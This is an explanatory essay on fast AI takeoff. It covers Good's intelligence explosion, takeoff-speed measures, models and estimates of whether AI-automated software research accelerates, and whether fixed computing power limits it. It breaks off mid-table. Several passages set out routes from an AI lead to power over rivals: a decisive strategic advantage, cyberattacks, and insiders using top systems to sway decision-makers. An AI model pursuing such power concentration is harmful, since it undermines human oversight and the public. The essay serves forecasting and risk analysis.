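# Fast AI takeoff: how quickly a software lead could become physical power

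## What a fast takeoff is, and the steps from software to physical power

In artificial intelligence (AI), a "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last months or a few years. The prospect matters mostly because of three linked claims: that AI systems will take over the research that improves AI, that progress will then accelerate, and that whoever controls the best systems will turn that lead into new technology, factories and weapons before anyone else can respond. The first two claims concern software, but the third concerns laboratories, building sites and armies, which change much more slowly, so a person can reasonably believe the first two and doubt the third.

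### Good's argument

The core idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than any human engineer could. The result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out that the process repeats, which Good left implicit. One AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building AI than the one before. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time.

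Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often omit. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, which was wrong. I would count that error against his timing more than against the mechanism, since the argument starts from a machine that nobody has built yet.

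Good gave no reason to think that each improvement would come as easily as the last. If the difficulty rises fast enough, progress becomes very slow. In one passage he also pictured a machine improving itself "gradually" by acquiring new equipment, whereas the version that worries people today involves software improvements alone, with no new equipment.

### Measuring the speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time between AI that matches people and AI that vastly exceeds them. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* recounts that Bostrom reserved "fast" for minutes to days and called months or years "moderate". Most of what people now call a fast takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

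Both endpoints in that definition are vague, so later writers have looked for something easier to observe. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, still measures ability, but by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020. It examines how long that share would take to rise from 20% to 100%.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by growth in world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by current standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today.

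*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with an example in which AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. The economy first doubles in a single year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that doubling begins, AI output is about 1% of human output. If human output stays flat, the world economy grows by roughly 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in those four years, just short of a doubling, and ordinary human growth makes up the difference. This takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though AI still produced only a ninth of what people did two years before the one-year doubling began. The classification is also sensitive to AI's growth rate. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the economy grows by only about half in the four years beforehand, and the takeoff counts as fast.

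Christiano expected a slow takeoff, reasoning that somebody will build a weaker but still very useful AI before an overwhelmingly powerful one. Past growth mostly fits this view. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for cases where the economy doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, where the records are sparse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, was not persuaded by this kind of reasoning and replied in 2021 that if an AI that transforms the solar system within days counts as a one-year doubling, then no four-year doubling will come before it.

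AI systems have become much more capable, but their measured effect on productivity is still small. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. In 2023 the limit was tasks of a few seconds. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centers has raised US output by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom. Those figures measure spending on AI, not work done by AI, and Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also finds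 small effects on productivity so far, and most firms using AI lightly or not at all.

Takeoff can also be measured by power over others, which can shift before growth in economic output speeds up. European states held much of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, well before world growth picked up in the nineteenth century. An AI takeoff could likewise determine who holds power while economic growth still looks ordinary.

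### Training, copies and computing power

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, together with the code that uses them. During training, chips process enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the numbers to improve the model's answers. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that training a new leading model takes about three months. Later refinement, known as post-training, takes much less time.

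After that the model is a file, and its owner can run as many copies at once as the available chips allow, whereas each human expert takes decades to train. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run enough copies to do about 20 million researcher-days of work per day, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. They divide the roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the half a million or so that models use on a research task of up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that future expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's, and that every chip is used for research rather than for customers. Even the low end of the range is far above the number of human researchers at the leading companies, which employ only thousands.

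Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of calculation that chips can do, and it depends on physical infrastructure. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion. For a typical smaller campus, roughly two-thirds of the money goes to computing equipment and the rest to property and power supply.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. With the same chips, better training methods produce a more capable model, and better methods for running it produce more copies or faster ones. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every four and a half months. Researchers often combine these gains into one quantity, software quality, though Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how best to weigh a more capable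 model against one that needs less computing power to run.

### Why software is the suspected fast path

A company that improves its model can use the new version for AI research almost immediately. Better hardware takes longer because it requires manufacturing and construction. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops by these delays, which differ enough to affect who ends up ahead.

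| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay in each round | Who gains if an explosion needs this loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data, code | About 3 months to train a new model | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the US |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to bring designs into factories and print a stock of chips | Also the chip supply chain, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
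| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building the factories | Years to build new factories | A broader industrial base, perhaps including China and the Gulf states |

Software is also the easiest of these to automate, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improving AI software is enough by itself to accelerate progress, even with a fixed stock of chips.

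### From better software to power over rivals

Better software could lead to faster and more numerous AI workers, then to new technology, physical production and finally power over rivals. Any of these steps can happen without the next one following. For example, ten million AI chemists would discover little if they had to share a few hundred laboratories.

Several things could slow software progress itself. Chan and colleagues point to diminishing returns, since most research fields have needed ever more labor to sustain the same rate of progress. Experiments also use computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and a long training run takes months however skilled the designers are. The evidence on how much these factors slow progress is mixed, and there is little direct evidence on the training delay. Forethought, a research organisation, has modelled whether software gains can outpace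 the diminishing returns. Even if they can, Ord expects growth to level off eventually, though perhaps only after an enormous rise.

Better software can give an AI workforce more copies or higher serial speed, which is the pace at which a single AI works through a chain of thought. Extra copies add labor and higher speed shortens the wait for any one answer, but neither makes the workers smarter. This is why Ord calls a loop that only cuts running costs a "labour explosion". Copies may also duplicate one another's work, and some problems have steps that must be done in order. Chan and colleagues add that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

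People disagree most about the step from AI workers to new technology. To make the disagreement explicit, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra suggests in *Not all short timelines are created equal* asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work. On the classic fast view, physical technology hardly changes during the software explosion, and then the resulting AI develops in months, weeks or days what would have taken people centuries. On what Cotra calls the slow view, the loop needs physical automation as well, so machines and factories change visibly along the way, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly, or merely to avoid slowing down.

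The speed of a takeoff depends heavily on how far reasoning can replace experiment. AI research is a favourable case for fast progress, because an AI can change some code, run it and see the result. In biology the feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive, and a system trained mainly on software problems may lack the data to predict what a cell will do.

A working design then has to be produced and put to use at scale. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI might speed up the design of vaccines, but people still have to manufacture them, distribute them and administer them one by one. Specialised materials need supply chains, and regulators may move slowly. Diffusion, the spread of a working technology into use, can also lag because firms are slow to reorganise. Production would be much less constrained if robots could build more robots and the factories that make them. Physical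 growth could then accelerate without human labour, in what some writers call an industrial explosion. However, Davidson and colleagues note that robotics has been a relatively slow-moving area of AI.

Whether production gives a country power over its rivals depends more on how far ahead its technology is than on how many months it leads by. Cotra gives the example of a country six months ahead in AI. The country could probably impose its will on everyone else, which Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, if those months amounted to centuries of progress in weapons, but not if they amounted to slightly better drones. The lead may also bring less power if rivals copy the technology or if the new capabilities favour defenders.

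A software lead could also bring power by a shorter route. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, where attacks don't require new factories. They also warn that people with privileged access to the best systems could use them to sway key decision-makers. Rivals who see such a lead coming have a reason to threaten or attack before it is complete.

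## Forethought's model of AI improving its own software

Once AI does all AI research, better software provides more research labor, but that labor has diminishing returns. On a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps accelerating only if the first effect outweighs the second. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) put both effects into a simple model and used past data to guess which is stronger.

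Eth and Davidson begin with a toy example. One AI researcher, running on a fixed set of chips, writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing but progress slows, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

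If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second doubling needs three papers and takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and the infinite series would finish eight months after the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce also doubles each time, so doublings speed up only if the number of papers each one needs grows by less than a factor of two.

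### The condition for acceleration

The general version comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies. Let A stand for software quality and E for research labor. Then

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

where dA/dt is the speed at which software quality improves and c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) reflects duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. λ is normally lower, because researchers working at the same time partly repeat one another's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 50%.

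The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = c × E^λ / A^β

When β is above zero, better software therefore makes further growth harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and can't repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

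As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Software quality can then grow at a constant rate only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so A doubles λ/β times each time E doubles. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r. Economists can estimate r before AI takes over the research by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research labor.

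Full automation changes where E comes from. When software quality doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate = c × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A when λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. When r is exactly 1, software quality grows exponentially, and when r is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. In the toy example, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

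Some papers use the letter r for the total exponent on A after automation, which is 1 + λ − β. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this exponent the total elasticity. The exponent passes 1 at the same point as λ/β, but the two numbers generally differ. For example, if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, λ/β is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.05.

Software progress can still be fast even if it fizzles. Eth and Davidson consider a case where software is doubling every month when full automation arrives. If duplicated effort is ignored, an r of 0.7 makes each doubling take 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Including the first month, that is a thirtyfold improvement in a bit under a year, which they compare very roughly with the recent yearly gain from software, hardware and spending together. With an r of 3, the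 next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

### Estimating r from past research

The best data Eth and Davidson found are on image recognition. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Comparing this with growth in the number of researchers gave an r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates of r for related fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems.

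Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the exercise for Epoch AI in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. As a stand-in for research labor, they used the number of papers published in each subfield. To measure software quality, they used existing estimates of how fast training became more efficient. Because those estimates give only one average growth rate per subfield, Ho and Whitfill started with deliberately vague assumptions about the exponents and used the data to narrow the range.

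The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, at 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Reinforcement learning has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extend below 1, so they are compatible with a fizzle, while the interval for language models only just excludes one.

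Paper counts are a poor measure of research labor. A count of language papers, for example, misses the computer vision researchers who developed residual connections, a technique that language models rely on. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including outside research would raise r, because academia has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies. Measured labor would then be larger, but it would have doubled fewer times.

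Forethought also tried measuring OpenAI's inputs directly. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in language models roughly tripled each year. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of the research input, as its share of spending suggests, r comes out just under 1.

Estimates of software progress also differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list figures for language models ranging from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining at small scale to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a model. Dividing each by the growth of OpenAI's staff alone gives an r from about 0.5 to 2.7. I don't think data like these can support a confident answer.

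### A tenfold faster pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how software progress would speed up if Ho and Whitfill's estimates still held after full automation. Averaging the central estimates over the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality would then multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before.

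They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is the recent pace for training efficiency. The second takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth only about two weeks. The pace reaches ten times its starting level after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software quality has risen 512-fold, and a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the doublings went on forever, they would take about 19 months in total, and software quality would become infinite. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall below 1, and the example depends on r not falling for at least nine doublings.

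The result is also very sensitive to λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They explain that the data cannot determine the two exponents separately, and they hope that the ratio is more reliable. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes a λ of 0.6 instead. With that value and the same r, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. A tenfold acceleration then needs about 20 doublings, or a million-fold improvement in software, and takes roughly three years.

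In another respect, the example is conservative, because Chan and colleagues start from today's pace of progress even though full automation would itself suddenly increase research labor.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden simulate an AI company that has just replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labor. The company's computing power stays fixed from then on, and nobody slows the work down to understand the new systems or make them safe.

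Their equation is the one above with two changes. Research now needs computing power for experiments as well as labor, and r falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero at a ceiling beyond which no further progress is possible. They ran the simulation many times, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
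| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace per doubling of parallel labor | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far below 900 times because researchers duplicate work and have to share the computing power for experiments. Five AI researchers surveyed estimated that AI progress as a whole would be 2 to 20 times faster, with an average that corresponds to about 10 times for software. Their answers about each source of improvement separately implied 28 times. A simple economic model gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems will have made some of the easy improvements before full automation.

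Their median for r comes from a chain of adjustments to Epoch's estimate for image recognition.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Up, because efficient training also yields smarter models | 2.8 |
| Up, for improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Down, because computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
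| Down, because researchers can no longer look for easy gains at new hardware scales | 1.7 |
| Down, because returns will worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Each of these steps changes r by more than 0.2, the gap between the final figure and the threshold. Davidson and Houlden therefore give only about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at all after the initial jump.

### How far software can improve

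The ceiling is the most speculative input. To estimate it, Davidson and Houlden start by comparing AI training with human learning. They put the brain's computation over a lifetime of learning at about 10^24 operations, and guess that training the first AI able to take over AI research will take about 10^28. Matching the brain would then make training 10,000 times as efficient. They allow for a gain of anywhere from a hundred to a million times.

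AI could also learn more efficiently than people do. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in perhaps 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one a second. Language models learn best from about 20 pieces of data per parameter (an adjustable number that plays a similar role to a brain connection). By that standard the brain is far too large for the data it gets, and a naive extrapolation suggests that a better balance could improve efficiency by a factor of more than 10,000. However, the best ratio for the brain might be quite different.

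Davidson and Houlden add smaller factors for other inefficiencies. Experts spend much of their lives learning things irrelevant to AI research, and even their relevant study material could be much better. Brains also work under tight physical constraints, such as slow signals and learning rules that depend only on nearby connections. Multiplied together, all the factors come to between 4 and 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 because some of the gains probably overlap, then add the 2 to 6 needed to match human learning, which gives the range of 6 to 16.

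They concede that gains of this size would far exceed anything on record. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the computing power needed to match OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700, or just under three factors of ten, between 2019 and 2026.

### What the simulation found

In 57% of runs, AI made at least three years of progress in one year, and in 18% it made at least ten. Davidson and Houlden round these figures to 60% and 20% and warn against trusting the exact numbers. A "year of progress" means a year of combined progress from software and computing power at the recent pace. They assume software has supplied half of that, so three years of overall progress require six years of software progress.

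For comparison, GPT-2 came out three years before the first ChatGPT, which came out about three years before OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden think progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year and might be more than ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a completely new approach to AI.

The one-year results depend less on the feedback loop than they might seem to. Fitting six years of software progress into one year requires an average speed-up of six, and the assumed range gives about a 60% chance that the initial jump alone is that large. Fitting in ten years of overall AI progress requires a speed-up of 20, and the chance that the initial jump is that large is about 17%. Both figures are close to the simulation's results, apparently because runs in which progress later accelerates roughly offset those in which it slows down.

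At the median inputs, the loop adds little. Each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, and r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling.

The feedback loop matters much more over shorter periods. Three years of progress fit into four months in 41% of runs, but the initial jump alone would be large enough for that in only about 21%. Ten years fit into four months in 12% of runs, and no initial jump in the assumed range could achieve that by itself. So someone who doubts that r exceeds 1 can still expect a year of very fast progress, but has much less reason to expect an explosion lasting a few months.

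Davidson and Houlden also tested two variations. In the first, the company must use some of its software gains to shorten training runs so that training doesn't delay the faster research. This barely changes the results, though Ord examines more closely how the length of each round affects an explosion. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to 32%, mainly because the simulation starts earlier, with a higher r and more room for improvement.

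### Growing computing power in the data

Every estimate of r above comes from a period when AI researchers had more computing power each year, so some of the gains they attribute to researchers may have come from the extra chips. Chan and colleagues point to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which greatly improves performance in large training runs but helps much less in small ones. They expect r to be lower than the historical data suggest if the stock of chips is fixed.

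Ho and Whitfill estimate this effect for the case where labor can partly replace computing power in research, in the way economists assume by default. If computing power supplies two-thirds of the research input and stops growing, only the remaining third responds to extra AI researchers. Their estimates of r then fall by two-thirds, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision, and the loop would die out in every subfield.

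Davidson and Houlden lower r by much less for the same problem, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most informative experiments are about as large as the training runs for leading models, and that those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers have never been able to run many more such experiments. If they had cut r by two-thirds instead, it would have fallen to 1.3, and the next step in their calculation would have lowered it to about 0.75. Much of the disagreement about whether an explosion is possible is about the size of this adjustment.

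Eth and Davidson reply that better software lets each experiment use less computing power, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them over time. Companies can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. With abundant labor, AI researchers could check experiments for mistakes before running them and stop them as soon as the result was clear, or concentrate on methods that need few large experiments. Even so, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, test more directly how well labor can replace computing power.

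### More copies and smarter copies

The step E = kA is exact only if better software lets the same chips run more copies of the same AI. The historical estimates of r, however, mostly measure the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. When training becomes more efficient, a company usually builds a smarter model instead of running more copies of the old one. Using those estimates for r means assuming that a model trained with twice the effective computing power can do the work of exactly twice as many researchers.

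Nobody knows whether that estimate of r is too high or too low. As Ho and Whitfill point out, r would be higher if intelligence matters much more than numbers. But if the aim is to make AI more intelligent, progress may also have been much slower than the efficiency figures suggest, which would lower r.

Davidson and Houlden address this problem with their first upward adjustment, from 1.4 to 2.8. Small machine learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, so they chose 2. As a check, they estimated r from running costs alone, ignoring any gain in intelligence, and got a value between 1 and 2.

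Tadepalli instead models the two kinds of progress separately. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power can do on tasks that AI has already mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the pace of research, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of AI researchers over more and more tasks. An explosion requires the returns to both to exceed 1.

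Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). The capability estimate relies on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In these tests, the length of task that the best AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work people still do.

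Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training, so it is not the probability of an explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. This counts against the argument that smarter AI will make up for weak efficiency gains, because in this model neither can replace the other.

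Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the work. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They find that for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since AI coding agents appeared. That gain has been rising, so they don't rule out reaching the threshold soon.

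### Extending the curve

Jones designed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers and the level of technology grow by a few percent a year. An explosion would multiply both by large factors within months. The equation also sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress, however short the time. Ho and Whitfill object that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

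Progress could also stall long before software as a whole approaches its limits. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-part system in which AI can improve only one part. If each part uses half the compute, cutting the improvable part's use to zero would only double the efficiency of the whole. Some components also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, can become at most twice as efficient. Both effects could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows down.

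Davidson and Houlden accept much of this. They model no specific way in which AI would improve software, and describe their work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They add that smooth trends could mislead in either direction, because current methods might stop yielding gains soon after full automation, or very capable AI might discover a far better approach. Their simulation therefore probably understates the chance of both extremes. They are also guessing that r falls gradually, and returns might instead collapse early or hold up until software is close to the ceiling.

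Better data would help more than better equations. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than all the other inputs combined. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. They also want to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only the few organisations with enough computing power to train a leading model could run that test at the largest scale.

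## Whitfill and Wu's test of whether computing power limits the loop

Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a change to an AI model will help. They usually train one version with the change and one without, and every comparison uses chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Full automation would add millions of AI researchers but no chips, and the new researchers would need some of the existing chips just to run.

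Whether software progress can still accelerate depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power, or how easily one can replace the other. If extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, the loop can continue on a fixed stock of chips. If it can't, most of the new researchers will be waiting for experimental results.

### How a fixed stock of chips limits research

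Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labor, K is computing power for experiments, and Y is the research effort they produce together. The weight α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1−ρ). The two inputs are substitutes when ρ is positive, which puts the elasticity above 1, and complements when ρ is negative, which puts it below 1. If they are complements, a large amount of one is of limited use without more of the other.

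Suppose labor (L) and computing power (K) each have a weight of 0.5, and L, K and research output (Y) all start at 1. If ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32. Unlimited labor therefore speeds up research at most 32-fold. If ρ is −0.5, the limit is 0.5^(−2), or fourfold.

| ρ | Elasticity | Research effort with 2 times the labor | With 900 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
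|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.46 | 240 | Unlimited |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 30 | Unlimited |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 3.7 | 4 |

The 900-fold column matches the increase in labor that Davidson and Houlden assumed at full automation. None of these figures is adjusted for duplicated work. If doubling research effort speeds up progress by only about 50%, as Davidson and Houlden also assumed, the 32-fold limit becomes eightfold.

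According to Whitfill and Wu, if the elasticity is above 1, labor eventually dominates, and progress in the feedback loop accelerates if the returns to research effort, r, exceed 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, only labor's share of the research input counts, which is why Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r fell by two-thirds. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

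A ceiling on research effort still allows a burst of progress. Suppose unlimited AI labor arrives all at once, none of the work is duplicated, and ρ is −0.2. Let β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, be 1, which is close to the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. Progress is at first 32 times as fast as before, then slows in proportion as software improves, and returns to its old pace once software is 32 times better, or has doubled five times. This would take a little over six months, compared with almost two years at the recent pace of 4.5 months per doubling. With ρ at −0.5, the burst lasts only two doublings, which take about five months instead of nine.

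The usual economic evidence suggests a low ceiling on how much labor can increase AI research without more chips. Tadepalli reports that models of AI-driven growth set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based partly on how readily capital and labor replace each other across the economy. If that range applied to labor and chips in AI research, with equal weights, unlimited labor would raise research effort only two- to fourfold. But AI research might differ from the rest of the economy, so Whitfill and Wu looked at what AI companies buy.

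### Wages, chip prices and four AI companies

A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will buy more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper. The more it shifts in response to a given price change, the more easily the inputs must replace each other. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared two ratios at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024: computing power per employee, and wages relative to the price of computing power. If the formula holds, the slope of the first ratio's logarithm against the second's is the elasticity of substitution.

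The companies publish little of this, so the data are partly guesswork. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. DeepMind's financial statements give average pay for most years, and OpenAI's give it for its years as a nonprofit. Whitfill and Wu estimated the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They took chip prices from cloud rental rates and guessed which chips each company used each year. They assumed each company's research computing was a third of its estimated training computing, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

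Their baseline estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, when wages double relative to the price of computing power, companies use about six times as much computing power per employee. Labor and chips would then be strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop the loop.

The baseline treats a unit of computing power as equally useful whatever the size of the leading models. But an experiment that was informative for GPT-2 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. In their second version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its leading models:

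number of experiments = x × research computing / training computing

The factor x reflects how well researchers can learn from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grew.

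Whitfill and Wu also simulated the uncertainty, which gave larger standard errors of 0.66 and 0.42. Even with these, the 95% interval is entirely above 1 in the baseline and entirely below 1 in the second version, so the difference between the two estimates is far larger than chance would explain.

### Why the data fit both answers

Both results depend on the fact that salaries became a smaller share of companies' research costs as the companies grew. If the rest of the spending is counted as buying computing power, companies spent a growing share on something that was getting much cheaper, which suggests that it was replacing labor. If it is counted as buying large experiments, the price of each one rose faster than wages because leading models grew so quickly. Companies then spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that labor couldn't replace it.

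Whitfill and Wu give an argument for each version. The baseline uses somewhat better data. But if the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the answer, and doing so changes it completely. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because they set research computing at a third of training computing. Training computing therefore appears on both sides of the second regression, so the two sides will move together closely whatever the true elasticity.

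The fixed one-third ratio also implies that the number of large experiments per company never changed in ten years. Both estimates would hold if the true ratio were constant at another value, but a change over time would distort them, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments implies a ratio of nine to one for the same company in the same year. Some of the gap may come from classifying work differently, but it still shows that outsiders know little about this input.

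Other choices about the data change the baseline more than the second version:

| Data or method | Baseline elasticity (standard error) | Elasticity with large experiments (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
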